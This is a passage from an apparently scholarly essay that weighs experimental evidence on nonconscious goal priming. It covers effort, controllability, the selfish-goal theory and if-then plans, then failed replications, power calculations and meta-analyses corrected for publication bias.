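He suggests several ways words about achievement could help people find words in a grid. They might make a participant feel powerful and energetic, so that effective ways of searching come to mind first. They might arouse a general desire to achieve, with the same result. Or they might make her want to do well when she faces a task that needs effort, and consciously set herself that goal. In this last case, she pursues the goal in the ordinary way, except that she doesn't know where the desire came from.

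A prime could also change what people do without giving them the goal that an observer would infer. Lumer mentions that a prime may make one option stand out, put a person in a certain role, or make the situation feel hostile or cooperative. In the fishing game, words such as "fair" might lead a player to expect fairness from the others. She might then return more fish because she thinks the stock will last, although her only goal is to end up with as many fish as possible.

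Lumer also explains why people would miss the influence. When they make a decision, possible actions and consequences come to mind by association, and recently activated ideas come to mind more easily. People usually estimate the overall value of each option rather than calculate it exactly, and an idea that keeps coming to mind can get too much weight in that estimate. The extra weight matters most when the options are about equally good. If a prime pushed someone towards a clearly worse option, Lumer thinks the person would probably notice and correct for it.

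An experimenter could test this last claim by repeating the choice between the word task and the cartoons and offering some participants a bonus for choosing the cartoons. If the primes change choices only when the two options are almost equally attractive, a modest bonus should remove their effect. But this would not settle whether the goal was conscious, because money might also outweigh an unconscious desire to finish the word task.

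We can't use the marks of a goal to choose between the two readings either. Bargh and Chartrand hold that a goal operates in the same way whether a person or the environment activates it. If so, an ordinary conscious desire to do well would also grow during a delay, persist after a signal to stop and bring someone back to an interrupted task. A closer resemblance between primed behaviour and conscious goal pursuit is better evidence that the behaviour involves a goal, but it isn't evidence that the goal is unconscious.

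### Telling the two readings apart

The most direct evidence against Lumer's reading comes from Chartrand and Bargh's experiment with hidden words, in which participants reported no goal, even under extensive questioning. But the questions came after the task. Participants might have forgotten a passing wish to work out what the person was like, or thought it too ordinary to count as a goal.

People's feelings provide less direct evidence. Oettingen, Grant and colleagues (2006), in *Nonconscious goal pursuit*, proposed that someone who acts on an unconscious goal is in an "explanatory vacuum", because she can't use the goal to explain her behaviour. In their experiment, participants worked on a task with a partner. Some consciously adopted a goal of being either accommodating or combative, while others were primed with one of these goals. Both methods changed behaviour as expected. Only those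 primed to be combative felt worse afterwards, apparently because they had broken a social norm without knowing why.

On Lumer's reading, these participants would have known that they wanted to be combative, and so would have had an explanation. This counts against him somewhat. But a participant who adopts a combative goal at an experimenter's suggestion also has an excuse for her behaviour. Someone who is conscious of wanting to be combative but can't identify why lacks that excuse, and may feel bad about it. A fairer comparison group would be people who chose to be combative on their own initiative.

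Parks-Stamm and colleagues tested the idea further with 131 students. Some first did a task with the goal of being fast, and others did it with the goal of being accurate. They then played a game whose name suggested cooperation, but priming gave some of them a competitive goal, which made them act quickly to beat their partner. The researchers expected that those who had earlier been told to be fast could explain their behaviour by that goal and so avoid the bad feeling, and the results supported this. This fits their view that people explain their behaviour to themselves with whatever plausible goal is available. But a student who knew she wanted to win might also have found the earlier instruction a comforting excuse.

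Their account of self-explanation makes answers in debriefing hard to interpret. They describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Researchers showed the command to walk only to the hemisphere that could not speak. When they asked why the patient had stood up, the speaking hemisphere gave a reason, such as wanting a soda. The patient was not lying, but the reason was false. If healthy people sometimes do the same, a participant who says she wanted to do well may have inferred it from how hard she worked. So whether or not participants report a goal, their answers do not show whether they were aware of it when they acted.

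It would be better to ask after the prime but before the target task, when participants have no behaviour to explain. An experimenter could describe the puzzles and have people rate how much they want to do well. Other participants would skip the rating, to check whether the question itself affects performance. As an invented example, suppose that in the control group each extra point on a seven-point scale goes with three more words found. If conscious desire explains the whole 4.5-word difference in the original experiment, the primed group should rate its desire about 1.5 points higher than the control group does. If a large primed group found 4.5 more words but reported no stronger desire, conscious desire would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

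Because ratings are imprecise, the test would understate the relation between ratings and words found, so a difference of less than 1.5 points could be enough. A negative result also wouldn't rule out Lumer's other suggestions, since a prime could bring better search strategies to mind without making anyone want to do well.

Wood et al. also cite Chris Loersch and Keith Payne's 2011 proposal that people act on a primed idea because they mistake it for their own thought. Someone thinking about money, for example, might conclude that she wants to stick to her budget. If so, telling participants that a word puzzle can keep them thinking about its words should weaken the effect, because they would no longer treat those thoughts as a sign of what they want. The warning might also make them deliberately resist the words, so the experimenter would need a comparison group that is warned about a different,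 harmless effect of the puzzle.

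## Experiments on the effort and control of primed goals

A person who doesn't know that a word primed her goal may still have to work hard at it, and she may still be able to give it up. Proponents of nonconscious goal pursuit differ in how much they claim about effort and control. Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, write that unconscious motivations respond effortlessly to their triggers and are especially useful when attention is divided. But their summary of the priming experiments lists effects on performance, mood, persistence and the like, none of which measures how much attention the pursuit takes. Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, use "automatic" to mean only that people are unaware of what triggers and guides their behaviour, and they set the other features aside.

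### Does a primed goal take up attention?

Experimenters can test efficiency by checking whether a second task disrupts the pursuit of a goal, or whether the pursuit disrupts the second task. Marien, Custers and colleagues (2012) took the latter approach in *Unconscious Goal Activation And The Hijacking Of The Executive Function*. They studied executive control, the limited capacity people use to hold back habitual responses, keep track of information and switch between tasks.

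Six experiments activated a goal by flashing words too briefly for participants to see. The goal was socialising, doing well academically or something the participant personally wanted. Participants then did an unrelated task, such as holding back a habitual response or finding errors in a text. Those primed with a goal did worse than the others, but only on tasks that needed executive control. The impairment was greater when the goal mattered more to the participant, and differences in motivation for the task did not explain it.

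A conscious goal impaired performance about as much as an unconscious one. If being unconscious made goal pursuit less demanding, the conscious goal should have impaired performance more. This is the best evidence that a goal can operate without awareness and still be inefficient.

However, the experiments measured how much capacity the goal used, whereas efficiency concerns how much it needs. A driver on an empty road may give changing gear her full attention even though it needs very little. Participants also had no chance to socialise while they looked for errors in a text. An unseen word might have made them think consciously about the weekend, which would be ordinary distraction.

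A test in the other direction would avoid both problems. An experimenter could repeat the first word-puzzle experiment of 2001 while half of each group held a long number in mind. Holding the number would probably lower scores in both groups. The prime's effect would be efficient if primed participants holding the number still found about 4.5 more words than control participants holding it, the same gap as in the original experiment, and not efficient if the gap closed.

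### Unseen rewards and extra effort

Experiments on rewards measure effort more directly. In 2007 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had people squeeze a handgrip for money. A picture of a pound or a penny showed how much was at stake each time. People squeezed harder for the pound, even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to tell which coin it was.

In 2009, Erik Bijleveld, Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts studied mental effort by measuring participants' pupils, which widen as effort increases. On each trial, participants could earn a coin worth 1 or 50 cents by remembering three or five digits. The coin appeared first, either clearly or too briefly to see. When participants had to remember five digits, their pupils widened more for the 50-cent coin, whether or not they could see it. When they had to remember only three, the coin's value made little difference.

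The unseen coin therefore made people use more of their capacity, the opposite of what an efficient pursuit would do. An earlier step, registering the coin's value, might still be efficient, but the experiment doesn't test this because participants had nothing else to do when the coin appeared. They also knew they were trying to remember digits to earn money, so the unseen coin changed how hard they pursued a conscious goal rather than giving them a new one.

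The extra effort was at least well placed, since it went to the difficult trials. But in 2012 Claire Zedelius, Harm Veling and Aarts found that unseen rewards can also make people waste effort. They showed high- and low-value coins for either 17 or 300 milliseconds before a memory task, and participants expected some of the coins to be unattainable. What a coin is worth working for depends on both facts:

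expected reward = value × chance of getting it.

An unattainable 50 cents is worth nothing, less than a certain 1 cent. When participants could see the coins clearly, the high value improved their performance only if the coin was attainable. When the coins were shown very briefly, the high value improved performance even if the coin was unattainable. In a second experiment, which did not require participants to combine value with attainability, brief and long presentations had similar effects. So awareness of a reward seems to matter for combining its value with knowledge of one's chances of getting it.

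The title of their paper calls this use of effort inefficient, meaning wasteful, which is different from needing much attention. A habit of checking a locked door twice, for example, may waste time but take hardly any thought.

Positive words can also raise effort. Papies and Aarts describe a 2008 experiment in which participants encountered words such as "exert" and "vigor", paired with either positive or neutral words, and then squeezed a handgrip on a signal. Both groups started squeezing earlier than people who had not encountered the exertion words, but only the group given positive words also squeezed harder. The idea of exertion apparently prepared the movement, and the positive feeling made people put more effort into it.

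*Does Goal Pursuit Require Conscious Awareness?* (Custers, Vermeent and Aarts, 2019) develops this into a theory of how primes work. Someone who often performs an action comes to associate it with its outcome, so thinking of the outcome prepares the action. If the outcome also carries a positive feeling, that feeling signals reward and increases effort. *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation*, a 2025 review, reports that unconscious goal pursuit can increase the maximum force people exert, and links this to activity in the brain's reward system. But muscular force is a poor measure of efficiency, because squeezing hard may take little attention.

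### Flexible pursuit and the ability to stop

In *Automatic and flexible* (2009), Ran Hassin, John Bargh and Leora Zimerman tested whether primed goals help people adapt when circumstances change. They primed some participants with achievement, then gave them the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards show shapes that differ in form, colour and number. The participant matches each card to one of four others and learns only whether she was right. Once she has found the rule, such as matching by colour, it changes without warning. If she keeps sorting by colour, psychologists call it a perseverative error.

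Primed participants made fewer of these errors. The second study used a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from several decks and have to learn which decks pay best. As mentioned earlier, primed participants in this study adapted better when the correct choices changed.

These results count against the idea that anything automatic must be rigid, but they don't show whether people can control the goal. Flexibility is the ability to change how one pursues a goal, while controllability is the ability to stop or change the pursuit itself. Someone who can't stop trying to win her father's approval may still be flexible, trying good marks, then jokes, then expensive presents. A man who always hums the same tune while cooking is rigid, but he may stop as soon as someone asks him to.

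In Moors's terms, the card-sorting study suggests that a primed goal can control how people sort. The goal is itself controllable if another of the person's goals can counteract it. To test this, an experimenter could announce partway through that the remaining cards don't count and ask participants to stop trying to do well. If the primed group still made fewer errors, the pursuit would be hard to stop.

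In the 2001 experiment on persistence, primed participants often ignored the signal to stop. Gollwitzer and Bargh explain that these participants cared enough about their scores to continue in secret. Because they were not trying to stop, the experiment does not test whether people can stop pursuing a primed goal when they try.

### What ends a primed goal

Primed goals can also lose their effect without the person deciding to drop them. In 2007 Aarts, Custers and Rob Holland exposed students to words for goals they usually value, such as partying, together with negative words, which reduced their motivation to pursue those goals. This fits the theory that a positive feeling turns an idea into a goal, although the later experiment by Engeser and colleagues found only a weak effect of this kind.

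If the effect is real, people do not always pursue a primed goal to completion. But the participants did not intend to lose interest in parties. The experimenters stopped the pursuit by adding another unnoticed influence, so the result does not show that participants could have stopped it themselves.

People also seem to resist some goals from the start. Gollwitzer and Bargh describe studies of goal contagion, in which participants read about someone whose behaviour implied a goal, such as making money, and then began to pursue that goal themselves. They did not adopt the goal when the other person pursued it in a socially unacceptable way. Their values apparently prevented them from doing so, much as egalitarian goals may prevent stereotypes from becoming active.

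It is less clear whether success ends a primed goal. In one experiment that Gollwitzer and Bargh report, participants primed to compete expected their opponents to be competitive too, but not if they had first been able to compete in another task, so satisfying the goal seemed to weaken it. In another, Chartrand primed achievement, then gave participants either easy or impossible anagrams. Those who solved the easy ones were in a better mood and did better on a later test of verbal ability, so success did not seem to weaken their goal.

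Gollwitzer and Bargh explain the second result by noting that people who reach a goal often then set themselves a harder one. This is plausible, but if success can either weaken a goal or strengthen it, the theory needs to predict which will happen. Failing at impossible anagrams might also have discouraged the comparison group, which would make success look more motivating than it was.

### When instructions limit the prime

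*The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance* (Seitchik and Harkins, 2014) examined how a primed goal combines with a conscious one. First, 187 students built sentences from jumbled words. For half the students, 12 of the 20 sentences contained a word about achievement. Then everyone had 12 minutes to list uses for a knife.

The experimenter told some students only to do their best. Others heard that earlier participants had produced up to 40 uses. The experimenter asked some of these students to strive for 40, and mentioned the number to the rest only as something that might interest them. Half of the students in each group expected the experimenter to count their uses, while the others handed in their lists anonymously. A second experiment, with 111 students, set targets of 28 and 45.

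| Instruction | Uses counted or anonymous | Mean without prime | Mean with prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | Counted | 27.5 | 34.2 |
| Do your best | Anonymous | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Strive for 40 | Counted | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Strive for 40 | Anonymous | 30.6 | 39.6 |
| 40 mentioned, no request to strive | Counted | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| 40 mentioned, no request to strive | Anonymous | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Strive for 28 | Counted | 27.9 | 27.6 |
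| Strive for 28 | Anonymous | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Strive for 45 | Counted | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Strive for 45 | Anonymous | 29.8 | 39.1 |

When told to do their best, primed students produced about seven or eight more uses than unprimed students, although the difference was not quite significant for those whose uses the experimenter would count. When the experimenter mentioned 40 without asking students to strive for it, the prime made almost no difference. With a target of 40 or 45, the prime helped only students who worked anonymously. No group averaged more than 40 even when the target was 45, so the students may have reached the limit of what they could do in 12 minutes.

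The target of 28 is therefore the most informative, because students could clearly have exceeded it. Those primed with achievement still stopped at about the same number as the rest. Seitchik and Harkins conclude that the instructions overrode the prime. They cite a similar result from a 1998 study by Neil Macrae and Lucy Johnston, in which an assistant dropped objects as participants walked between two sessions. Priming helpfulness did not make participants more helpful if they believed they were running late.

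The evidence that instructions change the effect of the prime is uneven. The first experiment had only about 14 students per group, so a real effect of several uses could easily appear as a difference of only one or two. Its overall analysis reports an effect of the prime, but not the interaction between prime and instructions needed to show that the instructions changed that effect. The second experiment did find that the effect differed between the two targets.

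The word "overrode" may also be too strong. The target of 28 set a standard for doing well, so a primed student may have satisfied her goal by reaching it. She may also have reached it sooner than the others, which a count taken after 12 minutes would not show. In either case, the prime did not compel students to keep going, and they limited its effect on their output without knowing they had been primed. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to stop striving altogether.

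### The selfish goal

The boldest claim about limited control is Julie Huang and Bargh's selfish-goal theory (2014), named after Richard Dawkins's metaphor of the selfish gene. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, even when this does not benefit the animal that carries them. Huang and Bargh argue that an active goal likewise steers a person's attention, judgement and behaviour towards its own completion, whether or not this serves the person's overall interests. They claim only that the goal influences people as if it wanted something.

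They set out four principles. The first is that goals can guide behaviour without conscious awareness and control. The second is that the most active goal reshapes how the person processes information. The third is that conscious and unconscious goals work in similar ways. The fourth is that a person's behaviour will look inconsistent over time as different goals take over. On this view, a man who diets all morning and eats a whole cake at night is following a different goal each time, and isn't weighing his interests badly on either occasion.

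A 2008 study by Bargh, Michelle Green and Gráinne Fitzsimons illustrates the second principle. Participants watched a job interview that another man interrupted, either rudely or politely. They expected to judge the applicant, but the experimenters asked them about the man who interrupted. Participants who had been looking for a good crime reporter liked the rude man better than other participants did, apparently because toughness suited the job they had in mind. Their goal was conscious, but they didn't intend it to affect their opinion of the man who interrupted.

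This side effect of a goal isn't evidence that people can't control it, because nobody asked participants to put the job out of their minds before judging the man. Huang and Bargh's first principle also joins awareness and control in one phrase, although each needs its own evidence.

In a commentary, the psychiatrist George Ainslie objected that goals must compete for a common currency of reward. If so, a person will keep pursuing a goal only while its expected reward exceeds that of the alternatives, and a change in what she stands to gain should weaken the goal's influence. The dieter would then be inconsistent because he values cake and health differently at different times of day, and his goals would not be independent of his interests.

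Evidence on who responds to primes also favours a closer link between goals and the person. In four studies, Hart and Albarracín found that words about achievement activated a goal to achieve in people who were strongly motivated to achieve, but a goal to have fun in people who were not. In a supermarket study that Papies and Aarts report, a flyer with words about dieting led overweight shoppers to buy fewer unhealthy snacks but did not affect shoppers of normal weight. In both cases, the prime's effect depended on what people already wanted, and in the supermarket it probably helped some shoppers do what they had long been trying to do.

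Huang and Bargh could reply that a prime can activate only goals a person already has, and that such a goal, once active, may still harm her other interests. That is possible, but to support it they would need cases in which people recognise that a primed goal is harming their interests, try to drop it and fail.

### If-then plans

People can also make a response partly automatic on purpose by forming what Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. This is a plan that serves a more general goal and takes the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y." For example, someone who wants to eat vegetarian food might decide, "If the waiter takes my order, then I will ask for a vegetarian meal."

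Such plans help because people often fail to act on good intentions. Gollwitzer and Bargh cite research in which 70% of women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps, but had not done so, said they had forgotten. A plan makes the chosen situation easier to notice and links it to a response. According to Gollwitzer and Bargh, the situation then triggers the response immediately, efficiently and without a further conscious intention.

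A 2001 study by Veronika Brandstätter, Angelika Lengfelder and Gollwitzer directly supports the claim that planned responses are efficient. Students pressed a key when numbers appeared on a screen while working on another task. Those who had planned to respond especially fast to one number did so, and the plan helped about as much when the other task was hard as when it was easy. The same kind of test would show whether a primed goal is efficient.

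Plans and primes differ most in how they begin. A person forms a plan deliberately and knows what it is for, so her later response comes from an intention, even if she doesn't decide on it again at the time. Custers and Aarts, in *The Unconscious Will*, note that behavioural scientists already accept that people can skilfully pursue a goal without attending to it once they have set it. The claim about primes is more controversial because the person never deliberately sets the goal.

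People probably keep some control over their plans as well. Paschal Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer found in 2005 that a plan's effect depended on the goal behind it, so the plan should lose its effect if a person abandons the goal. She might still start to order the vegetarian meal because the plan had made her ready to, and only then remember that she has changed her mind. The finding doesn't establish whether she could always catch herself in time.

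Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues reported in 2011 that if-then plans could shield people's behaviour from the influence of primes. A person can plan how to do her task without knowing what the prime will be, which fits Kiefer's account of control over unseen stimuli. If the 2011 finding is sound, people can control the effects of priming, at least when they prepare in advance.

The table compares the claims about primed goals with the evidence for each feature.

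| Feature | What proponents claim | What experimenters tested | What they only assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | People don't know that they have the goal or are pursuing it | Reports after the task about the prime's influence, the goal and how hard people had tried | That people who reported no goal had been unaware of it while acting |
| Unintentionality | A cue activates the goal without any decision to adopt it | Whether randomly assigned words changed behaviour | That people also did not intend the actions that served the goal |
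| Efficiency | The pursuit is effortless and works when attention is divided | Whether unseen goal words impaired another task, and whether unseen rewards increased effort; both did | That the pursuit would survive a demanding second task |
| Uncontrollability | In the boldest version, an active goal guides people without their control and even against their interests | Whether people persisted after a stop signal, adapted to new rules, or responded less to primes under certain instructions or after negative words | That people who tried to stop the pursuit would fail |

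## Replications and meta-analyses of goal priming

Experiments on the effort and control of primed goals are informative only if the primes worked. Psychologists have tested whether primes work by repeating some of the original studies and pooling the results of hundreds of others. The evidence bears on three separate questions: whether primes change behaviour, whether a goal produces the change, and whether people are unaware of what is happening. For example, a student who reads "win" and "succeed" in a puzzle might guess that the experimenter wants her to try hard, and do so. The prime would have changed her behaviour through a goal, but she would have been aware of what was happening.

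### Two failed replications

*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, by Christine Harris and three colleagues (2013), repeated the word-puzzle experiments of Bargh and colleagues. The original puzzles were no longer available, so Harris's team made new ones, with five layouts for each group in case one was easier. Participants drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter could not know whose puzzle contained the achievement words. The 48 primed students found 17.8 of the 30 hidden words on average, and the 50 control students found 19.4. In the second experiment, 66 students drew their family trees for five minutes before the test puzzles, because a delay had more than doubled the effect in the original study. Both groups found an average of 19.3 words.

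How much these failures matter depends on how small an effect the experiments could have detected. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Harris and colleagues estimated the original effect at 0.70. The average effect in meta-analyses of word primes is nearer 0.35, which would be a difference of about 1.3 words in these experiments.

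The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a true effect. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, first calculate

z = d × √(n₁ × n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)) − 1.96.

The power is roughly the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For the first experiment and a true effect of 0.35, z is 0.35 × 4.95 − 1.96 = −0.23, so the power is about 41%.

| True effect (d) | Power with groups of 48 and 50 | Power with groups of 32 and 34 | Chance that both experiments miss it |
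|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.35 | 41% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 13% | 73% |

If the true effect were as large as the original estimate, both experiments would almost never miss it. If it were 0.35, both would miss it about four times in ten, so two non-significant results are weak evidence against an effect of that size.

In the first experiment, d was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.15, which excludes an effect of 0.35. In the second, it was −0.03, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.45, which includes it. The precision-weighted average is about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.46 to 0.15. Even a modest benefit therefore looks unlikely for these puzzles and these students.

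In the replications, unlike the original, the experimenter waited outside the room, and Bargh, who reviewed the article, suggested that this might matter. Students in the replication also found fewer words than either original group. They had ten minutes for all three test puzzles, whereas the original students had ten minutes for each, according to Lumer. If he is right, the replication was a harder test, though it is not obvious why that would remove the effect.

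Practice may also explain the original result. Bargh and colleagues apparently used one priming puzzle for each group. If the achievement puzzle happened to have more words along a particular diagonal, and the test puzzles did too, solving it would have been better practice for the test, whatever the words meant.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Schoolbook Texts* cites several studies as successful replications of achievement priming. But a large, preregistered replication of an experiment by Baruch Eitam and colleagues did not reproduce the original finding that achievement words improved learning. (In a preregistered study, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.) Greenlees, Figgins and Kearney (2014), in *Can Achievement Goals be Primed in Competitive Tasks?*, found that achievement words did not improve the penalty kicks of university footballers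 competing for £50. The study provides almost no evidence about small effects, because each of its five groups had only 12 to 14 players. A simple comparison of two groups of 13 would detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations about 14% of the time. The players also already had a reason to want to win.

### How selective publication inflates an effect

Journals accept significant results more readily than null ones, and researchers often don't write up their null results. This publication bias does the most damage when studies are small. If many laboratories ran the original puzzle experiment with 39 people per group, a result would need a d of at least about 0.44 to be significant.

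If the true effect is 0.35, about a third of the laboratories will get a significant result, and those results will average about 0.59. If the true effect is zero, about one laboratory in forty will get a significant result in the expected direction, and those results will average about 0.53. Someone who sees only the significant results could hardly tell the two situations apart, because they differ mainly in how many nonsignificant results remain unpublished.

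Decisions researchers make after seeing the data can also push a result past the threshold for statistical significance. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, mention one study that dropped four outliers and another that mathematically transformed its scores. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but without preregistration nobody can check whether the researchers made them in advance.

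### Three meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, collected 352 effects from 133 studies in which people encountered words for an action or goal and experimenters then measured their behavior. The average effect size (d) was 0.33 under a model that assumes one true effect and 0.35 under one that lets the true effect vary between studies.

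Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found an average effect size of 0.37 across 862 effects from 351 studies. They started from the earlier database, then added pictures and primes such as money and God, which don't point to a particular action. The two datasets overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The larger one also covers much more than goals.

Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, included only achievement primes and outcomes relevant to work. They found an average of 0.44 across 43 effects and 3,449 participants. The average was 0.44 in laboratory experiments and 0.67 in field experiments, many of them in call centres. (These two subgroups add up to 48 effects and 3,819 participants, so some apparently count twice.)

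The field result is surprisingly large. In one field experiment, fundraisers who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money. Shanks and Vadillo note that a meta-analysis of 384 effects of consciously set goals found an average effect size of only 0.34. It would be odd if a photograph of a runner motivated people twice as much as a goal they had agreed to pursue.

### What the corrections assume

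Statisticians have several methods for estimating what a meta-analysis would have found without publication bias, and each relies on an assumption about the unpublished studies. Shanks and Vadillo applied these methods to 13 field effects from 683 participants. The last column shows each method's false-positive rate in simulations of the worst plausible conditions.

| Method | Main assumption | Estimated d (95% interval) | Worst-case false positives |
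|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | The available studies are a fair sample | 0.64 (0.41 to 0.88) | 63% |
| Trim-and-fill | Results should spread evenly around the average, so a gap on one side marks missing studies | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) | 39% |
| PET | Bias explains why less precise studies find larger effects, so extending the trend to a perfectly precise study removes it | −0.71 (−1.30 to −0.12) | 16% |
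| PEESE | As for PET, but bias grows with the square of the standard error | 0.03 (−0.29 to 0.35) | 29% |
| Three-parameter selection model | Non-significant results are less likely to enter the literature, by a constant factor | 0.30 (−0.11 to 0.70) | 14% |
| p-curve | The pattern of p-values among significant results reveals the true effect | 0.64 (no interval) | 88% |

Shanks and Vadillo rely on PET and the selection model, the only methods in their analysis with a false-positive rate below 20%. Neither gives clear evidence of a benefit. The PET estimate can't be taken literally, since it would mean that pictures of success make people much worse at their jobs. Shanks and Vadillo attribute this result to sampling error, and it shows how unstable such estimates are with 13 studies. The selection model's interval includes effects from slightly harmful to very helpful, so these experiments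 don't establish whether primes work in the workplace.

Latham and colleagues reply that firms won't hire more staff to enlarge a psychologist's sample, and that meta-analysis exists to overcome the low power of small studies. But pooling studies only reduces chance error. It can't make up for missing unpublished studies, and their search found just one unpublished experiment. They also report that an outside researcher found negligible publication bias in their overall dataset, although she did not examine the field studies separately. They deny choosing studies to favour their theory, pointing out that several of the field experiments they omitted were their own successes. This is a fair defence of their motives, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem.

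The larger set of word-priming studies is harder to dismiss, but its average effect after correction for publication bias also depends on the method. In Weingarten and colleagues' analysis, one version of trim-and-fill added nine missing studies and gave an average of 0.31, while another added 58 and gave 0.21. Unpublished studies averaged only 0.12. Using p-curve, they found that selective reporting alone could not explain the significant results, and that the typical study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting its effect. They also calculated that it would take tens of thousands of hidden null studies to cancel the effect, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the calculation takes the available results at face value.

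### An average across very different effects

Dai and colleagues concluded that the priming effect is moderate and holds up under corrections for bias. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies replicability, disputed this on his blog, Replication Index, in *Priming MAY Work* (January 2026) and *Priming: A Pathological Paradigm* (August 2026). Neither post is peer-reviewed. Most of the January post is an evaluation he asked ChatGPT to write, and phrases in the August post such as "Your reanalysis indicates" suggest that a chatbot helped draft it too.

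His main argument does not depend on who drafted it. An average above zero doesn't tell researchers what to expect from the next study if the true effects vary widely. For that they need a prediction interval. In Weingarten and colleagues' data, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.38. If they follow a bell curve around 0.35, 95% of them lie between

0.35 − 1.96 × 0.38 = −0.39 and 0.35 + 1.96 × 0.38 = 1.09.

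About 18% of effects would be below zero, meaning the prime has the opposite of the expected effect. Some primes might work well in some settings, but the average doesn't show which ones.

The preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' data, which the August post also highlights, had an average effect of about 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Schimmack calls this contrast fatal to a simple claim that priming is robust. That conclusion is too strong for evidence from three reports out of 224, but other priming research shows a similar gap. In a meta-analysis of money priming that Shanks and Vadillo describe, 62% of ordinary studies had positive results, compared with 11% of preregistered ones.

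### Who ran the replication

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, found 70 close replications of 49 findings. Only 12 of the replications produced a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 had at least one original author on the team.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% interval) |
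|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

If the 52 independent replications tested findings that were typically real and as large as the meta-analyses report, bad luck can't explain why all of them failed. Even if each replication had only a 40% chance of detecting its effect, the chance of 52 failures would be far below one in a billion. If the true effects were zero, 52 failures would be unsurprising.

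Original authors may get different results from independent teams because they know unpublished details of the procedure. They may also choose to repeat their most reliable findings, analyse the data more favourably or publish only the replications that succeed. They could test whether special skill explains the difference by training an independent team to run a preregistered study. Until such a study succeeds, the independent results deserve more weight.

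These results may not hold for goal priming, because social priming also includes effects of stereotypes and money, and an average near zero could include a few real effects among many false ones. But goal priming studies use the same kinds of primes and similarly small experiments, so there is no obvious reason to exempt them.

### Evidence about goals and awareness

If primes do change behaviour, the meta-analyses offer some evidence that goals are involved. A goal should affect behaviour more when people value what it would bring them. Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.45 for behaviour they classed as more valuable and 0.20 for less valuable behaviour. The effect was −0.06 when experimenters had lowered the value of the behaviour and 0.33 when they had left it alone.

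This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Only 21 of the 283 comparisons lowered the value, and these studies differed from the rest in other ways. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value weakened the effects of primes for a particular behaviour, but not of primes such as money. They also point out that a disincentive may lead people to consciously hold back behaviour that no goal had produced. The effect of value would then come from how people control the behaviour, not from what started it.

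The evidence on whether priming lasts through a delay is also unclear. Weingarten and colleagues found some sign that it does when people have no chance to satisfy the goal during the delay, but the 2021 meta-analysis that Latham and colleagues updated did not. In their update, Latham and colleagues report that achievement primes raised measures of the need for achievement (average d = 0.69). This fits a goal explanation, although thinking about achievement might raise these scores without making people want to achieve more.

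The evidence about awareness is even weaker. In Weingarten and colleagues' data, 72% of the studies used visible words, so participants knew about the primes. About three quarters included some question about awareness, but a question after the task can't establish that people had no goal in mind during it. According to the August post, only 38% of the effects in Dai and colleagues' larger dataset came from studies in which participants were questioned in the usual general-to-specific order. Dai and colleagues thought awareness was unlikely in the rest because priming effects are subtle, but this assumes what the studies needed to test.

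Hidden words provide better evidence than visible ones. After the milder trim-and-fill correction, they had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for visible words. If the effect came only from people noticing the words and guessing what the experimenter wanted, hiding the words should have removed it. This argument assumes that people couldn't see the words, and the tests of that have the weaknesses described earlier. The result also doesn't show that people were unaware of the resulting goal.

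| Evidence | Does the prime change behaviour? | Does a goal produce the change? | Is the person unaware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | Not in two word-puzzle experiments | Not tested, as there was no effect to explain | Not tested, for the same reason |
| Weingarten and colleagues | Yes on average, but less after correction | Some support from the role of value | Some evidence about hidden words, little about goals |
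| Dai and colleagues | Yes on average, but not in the few preregistered reports | Some support, for primes of a particular behaviour | Little evidence |
| Latham and colleagues | Yes on average, but the field result is disputed | Indirect support from measures of motivation | Not established by the averages |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | Not in independent replications of social priming | Not addressed | Not addressed |

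A study that answered all three questions would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.35 with 80% power requires about 128 people in each of two groups. Testing whether a goal is responsible for the effect requires more people. Experimenters could randomly make the goal valuable to half of each group and worthless to the other half. If they expected the effect to vanish when the goal was worthless, they would need about 256 people in each of the four resulting groups. They would also have to ask some participants what they wanted before the task began.

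### Why the features still come apart

The case for testing the four features of automaticity separately would stand even if every goal-priming result were false. An effect that doesn't exist has no features, so a failed replication is not an example of the features occurring together. Most counterexamples to the all-or-none view come from outside goal-priming research. Skilled typing, for example, is both intentional and efficient.

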